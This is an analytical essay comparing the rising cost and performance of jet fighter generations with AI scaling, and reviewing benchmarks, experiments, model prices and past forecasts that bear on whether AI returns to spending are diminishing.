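From the first generation of jet fighters to the third, performance grew faster than cost, so each dollar bought more performance. Fourth-generation fighters cost 85% more than third-generation ones but scored only 51% higher, and each extra point cost roughly twice as much as before. They gave less performance per dollar than the third generation, though still more than the first. If the scores measure value, fighters met the optimistic argument's condition through the third generation but not in the fourth.

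These figures make the newer aircraft look like better value than they were, because the costs, unlike the scores, assume a standard weight. American fighters got heavier over time, and in Johnstone's formula, halving an aircraft's weight cuts its cost by 56%. If the first-generation fighters in the sample weighed half the standard 30,000 pounds, they would have cost about $5.3 million each, or $1.35 million per point, less than for any later generation in the table. Without the weight adjustment, the actual price of a fighter rose 67-fold, from about $2 million in 1949 to $134 million in 2019.

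Johnstone's straight line uses actual prices, so it implies that every extra point costs the same. His data therefore fit roughly constant marginal returns about as well as they fit a doubling at the fourth generation. With only one average for each generation, it is hard to conclude more.

The scores may also not measure the right things. Stillion's *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* examines more than 1,450 air-to-air victories since 1965 and concludes that better sensors and missiles may be making extreme speed and maneuverability less useful. Fifth-generation fighters are slightly slower than their predecessors because their engine intakes have to hide the fan blades from radar. A score that gives points for speed would count this as a loss. AI benchmarks can similarly become outdated if they keep measuring an ability that has come to matter less to users.

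Even a perfect measure of performance would not show whether the aircraft were worth their price. Hartley (2022), in *Augustine, costs and defense industries*, points out that nobody has a measure of the money value of defense. Economists usually measure defense by what governments spend on it instead, which doesn't help in judging whether the spending was worthwhile. Continued purchases show that governments thought they needed better fighters, but governments can buy too much. There is better evidence of whether AI is worth its price, because its customers pay with their own money and can stop paying.

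### Where the new abilities came from

*Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation* (Lofgren, 2018) reproduces a chart from a 1972 government commission on procurement. It shows performance leveling off as more money goes into one technology, which suggests that long-run progress depends on finding new ones. The airspeed record followed this pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten, engineers improved each type of engine until it approached its limit, and then a different type took over and brought new abilities. The last type reached about 3,500 kilometers an hour, and the record still stands because nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor.

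The history of stealth shows that money alone may not buy the next ability. A radar detects an aircraft by the energy it reflects back, so the aircraft's shape can matter more than its size. The Soviet mathematician Petr Ufimtsev published the necessary theory in the 1960s, and the authorities let him because they thought nobody could use it. Computers of the time were too weak to calculate the reflections from something as complicated as an aircraft.

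By the mid-1970s, computers could do the calculation only for flat surfaces. The F-117, an American attack aircraft designed under that limit, had an angular body and was hard to fly. It was about the size of an F-18A and used the same engines, but it carried about a third of the payload and could not fight other aircraft. In the late 1980s, computers became powerful enough to handle curves, and designers could plan a true stealth fighter. Tint concludes that fourth-generation technology could not have produced one.

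Spending more on fighters in 1975 would therefore not have produced the ability that fifth-generation fighters have. Better computing made that ability possible, and the higher spending came afterwards. The aircraft comparison supports the claim that each generation brings something new, but not that higher spending is the cause. In AI, GPT-3's ability to learn from a prompt came mostly from greater scale, while the ability to reason at length came largely from a new way of training.

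### Fewer good aircraft or many cheap ones

During the Cold War, American "military reformers" wanted the Air Force to buy large numbers of simple fighters such as the F-5 and F-20 instead of sophisticated ones such as the F-15. Lambeth's *Pitfalls in Fighter Force Planning* describes their dispute with military leaders and the aerospace industry. AI customers have a similar choice between one attempt by the newest model and many by an older one.

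Analysts often weigh quality against numbers with Lanchester's square law, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Suppose side A has A aircraft, side B has B, and every aircraft can fire at any enemy. Each A aircraft destroys enemies at rate a, and each B aircraft at rate b, so side A loses aircraft at rate bB and side B at rate aA. The quantities aA² and bB² therefore both shrink at rate 2abAB, and the difference between them stays constant. The side whose quantity is larger at the start wins.

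This formula squares the number of aircraft because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs aircraft nine times as good to match its enemy.

By Johnstone's averages, the price of 100 fourth-generation fighters would buy 422 first-generation ones, and each newer fighter scores 5.2 times as high as an older one. If the scores measure quality, the newer fighters' strength is 5.2 × 100², or about 52,000, and the older fighters' strength is 422², or about 178,000. The older fighters would shoot down all 100 of the newer ones and lose only 67 of their own. The newer fighters would have to be about 18 times as good to break even.

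However, this calculation probably doesn't use the scores as TASC intended. A score of 20 is supposed to mean that one aircraft is worth two F-4Bs on the same mission, so the score already measures how many aircraft one can replace. On that reading, one fourth-generation fighter can replace 5.2 first-generation ones and costs as much as 4.2, so the newer force has a small advantage. Its quality advantage under the square law would then be about 27 instead of 5.2. The weight of the early jets also matters, because if they cost half as much as Johnstone's standard figure, the cheaper force would win on either reading.

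A more basic objection is that first-generation jets could not fight the way the formula assumes. They usually had no radar and carried guns instead of guided missiles, so they could neither find a modern fighter at long range nor hit it. If b is zero, bB² is zero no matter how large B is. The newer side's only concern would be running out of missiles and fuel.

Stealth lowers b, but not to zero. In Tint's example, a radar detects an ordinary target at 18 miles. It detects a target that reflects a tenth as much energy at 10 miles, and one that reflects a hundredth as much at 5.6 miles. Detection range falls only as the fourth root of the reflected energy, so halving the range takes a 16-fold reduction in reflection. Stealth measured by detection range therefore has steeply diminishing returns.

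The benefit in combat can still be large. Suppose two fighters have this radar and fly towards each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles an hour. One is an ordinary target, and the other reflects a hundredth as much of the radar signal. The stealthy aircraft's pilot sees the other fighter 37 seconds before being seen, which may be enough time to fire first and turn away. A smooth, slowing improvement in one measure can produce a decisive advantage in another, and falling loss can do the same in AI.

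Firing first can also overcome a large disadvantage in numbers. In the example with 100 newer fighters against 422 older jets, assume the lower figure for the quality edge, 5.2. If the older jets could fight back once they were close enough, the newer fighters would have to shoot down about 195 of them before that point to have an even chance. That is about two kills each, so the outcome depends on how often missiles hit.

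### How long a quality edge lasts

In the RAND Corporation briefing *Air Combat Past, Present and Future*, Stillion and Perdue (2008) examined whether superior American fighters could defeat a much larger Chinese force near Taiwan. They estimated that China would outnumber the United States about three to one if American fighters could use Kadena, an air base in Japan. If the fighters had to fly from Guam, the distance would limit the F-22, the best American fighter, to about 138 flights a day against more than 1,300 Chinese flights, a ratio of about ten to one. Under the square law, American fighters would need to be 9 times as good in the first case and 100 times as good in the second.

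To find out how large an advantage in quality can be, Stillion and Perdue looked at JV 44, a German unit that flew the Me-262 jet in 1945. The jet was 24% faster than the American escort fighters, and at least half of the unit's roughly 50 pilots were aces. Each of the unit's flights was more than 20 times as deadly as one by a typical German unit. But American pilots shot the jets down about as easily as they had shot down propeller aircraft a year earlier, so the unit's overall advantage was only about 9 to 1. From this, Stillion and Perdue concluded that quality can't make up for being outnumbered by more than about three to one.

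That limit depends heavily on one small unit and on the square law. The Me-262 was also better at attacking than at surviving, while stealth is meant to help with both. The briefing says the Israeli air force had a large enough edge in 1982 and that coalition forces may have had one in the 1991 Gulf War, though they also outnumbered the Iraqis. Overwhelming superiority is therefore possible, but the briefing gives no large-scale example of it between comparable powers in the Second World War or Korea.

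An advantage in missiles can disappear quickly. American planners expected the Sparrow missile to hit 70% of the time in Vietnam, but it hit only 8% of the time. The heat-seeking Sidewinder hit only 15% of the time there, because enemy pilots learned to turn so that it could no longer detect their hot exhausts. An improved version hit 73% of the time in the Falklands War of 1982. Other countries then equipped their aircraft with decoy flares, and a still newer version hit only 23% of the time in the Gulf War.

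By 2008, the longer-range missile that replaced the Sparrow had made six kills beyond visual range with 13 shots, a success rate of 46%, though most of the targets had no working radar and none used jamming. At that rate, the 100 fighters in the earlier example would need between four and five missiles each to shoot down 195 aircraft in time. At the Sparrow's 8%, they would need 24 each, but the most heavily armed Russian fighters in the briefing carry 14.

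Gilbert's *Strategic Implications of US Fighter Force Reductions* (2011) also used Lanchester's equations to study how stealth, missiles and electronic attack affect a shrinking force. Such models show how much the results depend on each assumption, but they can't establish how well stealth will work against an opponent who has spent years preparing for it. Stillion and Perdue note that longer-wavelength radars can already detect aircraft whose shape hides them from ordinary radar.

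### How far the comparison carries over to AI

An air force has to build every additional fighter, while an AI developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost. Training a model is therefore comparable to developing an aircraft, and Johnstone's figures, which leave out development, are comparable to the price of running a model. Suppose a training run and a fighter's development each cost $20 billion. Development would add $100 million to the cost of each of the 200 sixth-generation fighters the Air Force originally planned to buy. The training run would add $20 per user if the model had a billion users. An AI developer can therefore justify much higher development costs than an aircraft developer can.

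Because copying a model is cheap, it is also easier to use many copies of an old model in place of a new one. Aircraft makers get better at building the same fighter, but slowly. Hartley reports that each doubling of output traditionally cut the labor needed per aircraft by 20%, but only by 9% for the F-35. At that rate, the 1,300th F-35 takes about 30% less labor than the 100th. The price of a fixed AI ability falls 13-fold a year, so a customer who waits a year to buy the abilities of the current best model saves a far larger share of the price than an air force that waits decades to buy the current best fighter.

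Whether many copies can match one better model depends on how their efforts combine. Under the square law, four aircraft have 16 times the strength of one, but each repeated attempt at an AI task adds less than the one before. If an older model succeeds on 20% of its attempts, four attempts are only about three times as likely to produce a success as one. So for a single hard task, extra copies of an old model help less than extra aircraft do in a battle, and quality matters more. A thousand separate easy tasks can be divided among the copies, so a cheap model may be all the customer needs.

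A fighter's value also depends mainly on how it compares with the enemy's fighters. One explanation Hartley lists for rising costs is that weapons are a "tournament good", meaning that a country gains by having a better one than its rival. If both sides buy fighters that are twice as good, both pay more and neither is safer. The missile record shows the same thing happening to a particular ability, which lost its value because opponents adapted, not because it got worse.

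Some uses of AI are competitive in the same way. A bank's fraud detection has to keep up with the fraudsters' models, and a company may buy a better model mostly because its competitors have one. But a mathematical proof remains valid and a new drug still works when a rival has the same AI. New abilities can have lasting value in uses like these, so the benefits of AI could grow in a way that those of fighters can't. However, rivalry gives buyers a reason to keep paying for small improvements, while someone who uses AI to draft letters has no such reason.

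The two industries also differ in how total spending has changed. Fighters have become more expensive, but lower production has offset most of the increase. When a typical second-generation fighter reached its hundredth aircraft, factories were making 125 a year, compared with 33 a year for the fifth generation. Multiplying these rates by Johnstone's costs gives rough yearly spending of $2.7 billion on the second-generation model and $3.7 billion on the fifth-generation one. Cost per aircraft rose more than fivefold, while yearly spending rose by only about 40%.

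Britain's fighter fleet also shrank. Its air force had about 1,000 Hunters in 1955 and 160 Typhoons in 2021, according to Hartley. Air forces responded to rising costs by buying fewer aircraft, while AI developers have multiplied their total spending. Air forces never had exponentially growing budgets, so the history of fighters can't show whether such budgets pay for themselves.

### Whether new abilities have to cost more

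The comparison assumes that fighters cost more because they can do more. CSIS cites a 2009 study by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no growth in cost. Both are complicated products, so complexity alone can't explain why fighters became more expensive. CSIS attributes the increase partly to mergers that left few suppliers, contracts that reimburse a company's costs, and the way the Pentagon sets its requirements.

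SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is evidence that the buyer's methods affect cost. SpaceX spent about $400 million developing it, including the cost of a smaller predecessor. NASA estimated with its own cost model that developing a rocket with the same specifications would cost almost $4 billion in a normal government program and $1.7 billion in a more commercial one.

But procurement can't be the whole explanation, because the price of airliners has risen too, even though airlines are commercial customers with a choice of suppliers. In Johnstone's data on 46 models, the list price per pound rose by 2.4% a year for short-range jets and 2.0% for long-range ones, after inflation. These rates are about half the 4.4% a year for fighters, so commercial buyers seem to have slowed the increase but not stopped it.

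Computer chips are in some ways a better comparison for AI than either kind of aircraft. Manufacturers sell them in very large numbers to customers who can refuse to pay more, and a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A chip's price can also stay flat while the cost of developing the next one rises, because so many buyers share that cost. If AI follows this pattern, new abilities could reach users at stable prices even as training runs become more expensive. The DARPA finding makes aircraft a weaker comparison for AI, but it supports the hope that benefits will keep up with costs, as they did for chips.

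### Cheap drones and small models

Air forces have recently begun to return to larger numbers of aircraft. *Rethinking Augustine's Law* (Brauer, Hartley and Markowski, 2021) contrasts Augustine's ever more expensive aircraft with a battlefield that relies increasingly on many small, cheap and expendable systems, which are linked and largely autonomous. The US Air Force's version is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside piloted fighters. Each would cost $25 million to $30 million, according to figures CSIS compiled in 2024, about a tenth of the price of a piloted sixth-generation fighter.

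An air force could buy 10 to 12 of these drones for the price of one $300 million fighter. Under the square law, the fighter would have to be 100 to 144 times as good as a drone to be the better purchase, assuming the drones could find and hit it. They may not be able to, because the sensors and stealth they would need are much of what makes a fighter expensive. The drones are like small AI models, which are cheap enough to use in large numbers but can't always do the job.

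Drones have been getting more expensive, too. The current program's predecessor aimed for a price of $3 million, so the expected price rose about tenfold in eight years. In a battle that follows the square law, a drone at the new price has to be 70 to 100 times as good as one at the old price to make up for the smaller number of drones. Hartley warns that drones may cost as much as modern fighters by the time they can replace those fighters. Small AI models, by contrast, have gained abilities that until recently only the largest models had.

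The Air Force plans to use both kinds of aircraft. Tint expects the crew of a sixth-generation fighter to direct a group of drones that carry extra weapons, jam radars or act as decoys. Cheap drones would then make the fighter more valuable. Some developers divide their work between AI models in a similar way, sending most of it to inexpensive models and paying a large premium for the rest. A better frontier model then has to be worth its price only on the tasks that the cheap models can't do.

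## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Falling loss, rising benchmark scores and growing yearly spending don't distinguish the two views. All three would occur if benefits kept pace with cost, but they can also occur with diminishing returns. Both sides accept the scaling laws, so OpenAI's falling loss is what both would expect. Benchmark scores rise with better methods as well as bigger budgets. A company may spend more because it expects a good return or because it fears losing customers to a rival.

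If scores stopped rising while training compute kept growing, that would be strong evidence against the optimistic view. Continued gains would be less informative because they are also consistent with the sceptical view, since returns can diminish without scores reaching a plateau.

The two views differ on how much each new generation of models is worth. In the table, each generation takes ten times the resources of the last.

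| Observation | If benefits keep pace with cost | If returns diminish |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained the same way at different scales do paid work | The value of the work rises at least tenfold per step | It rises less than tenfold |
| An older model gets the newest model's budget | Tasks of great and growing value stay out of its reach | It can do most of the valuable tasks |
| Customers choose between the newest model and the next best | What they pay extra grows as fast as the added cost | It covers a smaller share of the cost each time |
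| Compute grows by equal multiples | New abilities keep arriving, and later ones are worth far more | They become rarer, or are worth little more than earlier ones |

Nobody has made any of these observations cleanly. Most arguments rely on records of rising scores, the broadest of which is the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score close to 100%. The index gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index among them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

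expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the models' scores, without using release dates or compute. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

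WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that the record is above the earlier trend, but caution that it is just one data point. Scores also change as Epoch AI adds results and revises its method. Astra's overall score was 166 when Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported subject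 scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Because the subject scores differ, the overall score depends on the mix of tests.

Points on the index don't correspond to any natural unit of value. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, and could have chosen any other two numbers. Even the steady rise of 14 points a year depends on the choice of scale. One could replace C with a number that doubles every 5 points, rewrite the formula to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. On that scale, the best models' scores would grow about sevenfold a year.

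It is reasonable to count each doubling of METR's time horizon as an equal step, because Epoch AI found when it launched its index that a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to one doubling. Neither scale is in dollars, and the same progress can look linear on the index and exponential in time horizons. So neither a straight-line rise in capability against exponentially rising costs nor exponential growth in time horizons settles whether returns are diminishing.

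One number may not be enough to describe ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks that are trivial for people are hard for AI models, and it gives each model four abilities instead of one.

High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the same standards as people's work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that their successors, which top the index, still did not meet the standard for an employee.

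### One recipe at several scales

To measure the return on scale directly, a developer could train several models with the same methods and sources of text, each with ten times the compute of the last. Researchers would randomly assign the models to clients with real jobs, then add up the value of the work the clients accepted and subtract the cost of checking it. Returns diminish if this net value rises less than tenfold per step. Because the methods stay fixed, the experiment would not measure how fast methods improve.

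The closest existing data come from Meta's Llama models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, examined three generations of Llama, each with four models trained by the same recipe. Within each generation, they took capability to rise with the logarithm of compute:

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute, k is the gain from scale, and b reflects the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues also found that time horizons are roughly proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is on the paper's original scale, not the index's. The two formulas together imply that time horizons grow as compute to the power 3.69k. The last column of the table shows the factor by which a task's value would have to rise with each doubling of its length for value to keep up with compute.

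| Llama generation | k | Power of compute | Increase in value needed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 2.6-fold |
| 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 4.8-fold |

The power is below 1 in all three generations, so with fixed methods each extra hour of task length takes more compute than the last. But Ho and colleagues fitted the time-horizon formula to models from several developers with different methods, so it may not hold within one generation of Llama. The results are similar to the earlier estimate of 0.57 but don't independently confirm it, because that estimate used the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, which Ho and colleagues derived from these same values of k.

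Merali's experiments measured work more directly. In the one with consultants, analysts and managers, ten times as much compute saved about 6% of the time, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect was clearer in an earlier experiment with translators, where ten times as much compute cut the time taken by 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. At that rate of time saving, output per hour would grow as compute to the power 0.057. This exponent is about twice the figure for the other professions, but still far below 1, the value at which output would grow in proportion to compute.

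These are steeply diminishing returns for work that people can already do. Neither experiment could measure the value of work that only a larger model can do. Merali also found that progress over time helped less with tasks that required outside software. The time needed fell by about 4.8% a year for these tasks, which was not statistically significant, and by 10.7% a year for analysis and writing.

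Holding methods fixed can also bias the result. In Davidson's example, mixture of experts barely helps a small model but makes a large one four times as efficient to train. An experimenter would underestimate the return on scale by choosing a training recipe that suits small models, and overestimate it by choosing one that suits large models. A fairer design would give researchers the same amount of time to adjust the recipe at each scale, using only ideas known at the start.

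### An older model with the same budget

Another experiment would add monetary values to the substitution test. Researchers would list tasks with agreed values and record how much it costs to run the newest model on them. They would then spend the same total on an older, cheaper model, using more copies, longer running time or better tools. Finally, they would measure the value of the tasks that the older model still can't do, and whether that value grows from one generation to the next.

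In 2024, older or weaker models often did well in such comparisons. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues reported in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that an open DeepSeek model could fix as many software bugs as the leading closed models, for less than a third of the price, when it was given several attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters always solved more than one with 70 billion when both used the same compute. These results counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so they assumed that someone could pick out the right answer without spending more money or compute.

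*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured how much that assumption matters. It tested small models on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring systems and repairing code. The table compares Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models. It gives the percentage of tasks each model completed on an easier benchmark, TBLite, and a harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

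| Model and method | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one attempt | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen, 32 attempts, Qwen picks one | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| Qwen, 32 attempts, GLM picks one | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen, 32 attempts, perfect checker picks one | 85.0 | 56.2 |
| GLM, one attempt | 72.8 | 62.3 |

Qwen beat a single attempt by GLM only on the easier benchmark, and only with a perfect checker. When Qwen had to choose among its own attempts, it stayed well behind GLM on both benchmarks. Tmax-9B, a specially trained version of Qwen, did better than Qwen on the harder benchmark, completing 61.8% of the tasks with 32 attempts and a perfect checker. GLM completed about as many in one attempt. On the easier benchmark, Tmax-9B completed 84.0%, slightly fewer than Qwen.

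Some tasks did seem out of reach. On one of them, GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none, although Qwen had estimated its chance of success at 88%. But 32 failures don't prove a task is impossible. A model with a 9% chance on each attempt would fail 32 times in a row about one time in 20, and a larger budget might pay for hundreds of attempts.

Suvarna and colleagues gave both models the same number of attempts rather than the same budget, and they compared small and large models of about the same date rather than old and new ones. A proper test would also have to count the cost of checking the older model's answers. Running a test program costs almost nothing, but having a lawyer read 32 versions of a contract could cost more than using the better model. The older model could therefore be a close substitute for the newer one in programming but a poor substitute in law.

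If the older model failed at valuable tasks even with the full budget, those tasks might still be worth less than the newer model cost to develop. The result also wouldn't show how long the newer model will keep its advantage.

### What customers pay for the newest model

A developer could offer its newest model to different customers at randomly chosen prices and count how many switch to the next best model at each price. This would let it estimate how much more the newest model is worth to them. It would then subtract the extra cost of running that model and divide the rest by the added cost of developing it. If that ratio fell from one generation to the next, the developer's returns would be diminishing.

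Public data are mostly list prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, which it describes as half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Opus therefore costs about $4 and $20, so a customer who chooses Fable pays about twice as much per token.

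Many customers have little reason to do so. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable won't be noticeably better than Opus for most purposes, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks, so their benchmark covers only fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading.

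This is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it may seem, because revenue from a few demanding uses can cover the cost of a model that most people don't need. Suppose customers buy 100 trillion output tokens a year from the newest model at a premium of $20 per million. The premium brings in $2 billion, and if half of that covers higher running costs, $1 billion is left for development. If the next generation costs ten times as much to develop, the amount left would have to grow to $10 billion. A higher premium or more use could make up the difference, even if most customers never switch.

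Competition makes the premium hard to interpret. If two companies each spend $10 billion and produce equally good models, neither can charge a premium over the other, even if both models are worth far more to users than any earlier model. Measuring the return on the extra spending would require comparing each model with the best one that would exist if nobody had spent the extra money.

### How often new abilities arrive

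Researchers could also look for a pattern in the amounts of compute at which new abilities appear. An independent panel would write a long list of tasks in advance, from easy ones to some far beyond current models, and estimate what each is worth. A developer would then train a series of models with the same methods, each using three times the compute of the last. Researchers would record which model first managed each task and check that earlier models couldn't do it with more attempts or time.

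Even if new abilities arrived at a regular rate, that would not settle the dispute. If one arrived with every tenfold increase in compute, each would cost about ten times as much as the one before. Benefits would keep pace with cost only if each new ability were worth about ten times as much as the last, or if the number arriving at each step grew tenfold. If new abilities became rarer, each would have to be worth even more.

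Wei and colleagues' catalogue gives the compute at which some abilities appeared, but it combines models with different designs and lists abilities that researchers noticed afterwards. Ho and colleagues fitted straight lines to the Llama models, which suggest that multiplying compute by the same factor raises scores on their scale by roughly the same amount each time. But because that scale averages many tests, it can't show whether the gains came from a few new abilities or from slightly better performance across all the tests.

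Researchers also tend to write new benchmarks that are just beyond the best models. Ho and colleagues found that benchmarks have become harder as models have become more capable. As long as this continues, the next model will probably pass some of the new tests, and new abilities will seem to arrive regularly even if valuable ones are becoming rare. A list of tasks fixed in advance would avoid this problem, but the hardest tasks would be difficult to rank, because when nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, there is little evidence of how hard it is.

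The pattern must also be measured against compute rather than time. With compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If growth slowed to twofold a year, a tenfold increase would take about 40 months, and new abilities would arrive less than half as often even though the return on each tenfold increase had not changed.

### How past forecasts turned out

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, December 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made one of the starkest forecasts of diminishing returns. Lohn used results on 23 programming problems that OpenAI had published alongside GPT-4 to estimate that a model that cost $10 million to train would solve them 64% of the time, and one that cost $100 million 74% of the time. He extrapolated that a billion-dollar model would reach about 80% and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%.

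The record on this programming test was already 94.4%, which people had achieved by adapting GPT-4. Lohn calculated that reaching it through scale alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. He presented this contrast as evidence that ingenuity can outperform investment. The record shows that the curve for scaling with fixed methods was a poor guide to how fast models would improve at programming. It doesn't refute Lohn's forecast, which was about scale alone and remains untested because nobody has trained a trillion-dollar model with GPT-4's methods.

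Lohn's percentages also make the returns look worse than they may be, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The trillion-dollar model would fail about a third as often as GPT-4, for 10,000 times the money. That is still expensive, but the improvement's value depends on how much the failures harm users. Lohn allowed that small improvements might "unlock" valuable abilities.

In the same report, Lohn saw signs that growth in training compute was slowing, and thought diminishing returns were already reducing the drive for larger models. But according to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers evidently thought the returns were worth having, though they could be wrong.

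More recent forecasts have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
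|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though that result had not yet been formally validated. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed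 in November, 28 years earlier than the median forecast. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Some forecasts were accurate, and one may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, when the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $131 billion by late autumn.

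Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't realize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Epoch AI's formula also implies this, because when a score is far below 50%, equal gains in capability multiply the score by about the same factor.

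These results are strong evidence that AI improved faster than most people expected, but they provide little evidence about returns to spending. A forecaster who expected compute to triple in a year when it grew fivefold would have predicted scores that were too low, even if every scaling law held exactly. The revenue figures come closest to measuring value, but they leave out what the companies spent to earn that revenue.

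Ord's forecast is more relevant because it concerns how much scaling contributes to progress. In February 2026, in the thread he opened with Tremlett, he predicted that this contribution would fall by roughly half. He expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He expected this delay because developers could still expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

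The slowdown has not shown up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the latest record is above the trend. But Ord had said the slowdown might be small, and he warned that benchmarks could hide it. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and benchmarks contain many of those, so scores may rise faster than performance on other work. In the same thread, Ben West asked whether steady progress through the end of 2026 would be evidence that developers had found a new way to scale. Ord listed in reply the gains still available from existing methods, so steady progress through 2026 would be only weak evidence against his view.

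Ord's forecast for 2027 will be hard to score without data on compute. If the index rises by 7 points that year instead of 14, returns to scale might have fallen, or developers might have increased their compute more slowly because they ran short of chips or power. A rise of 14 points wouldn't prove Ord wrong, because better methods, perhaps found by AI systems themselves, could make up for a smaller contribution from scaling. Judging the forecast would require knowing how much compute went into each new model and how well a model trained with the same methods and less compute would have done.
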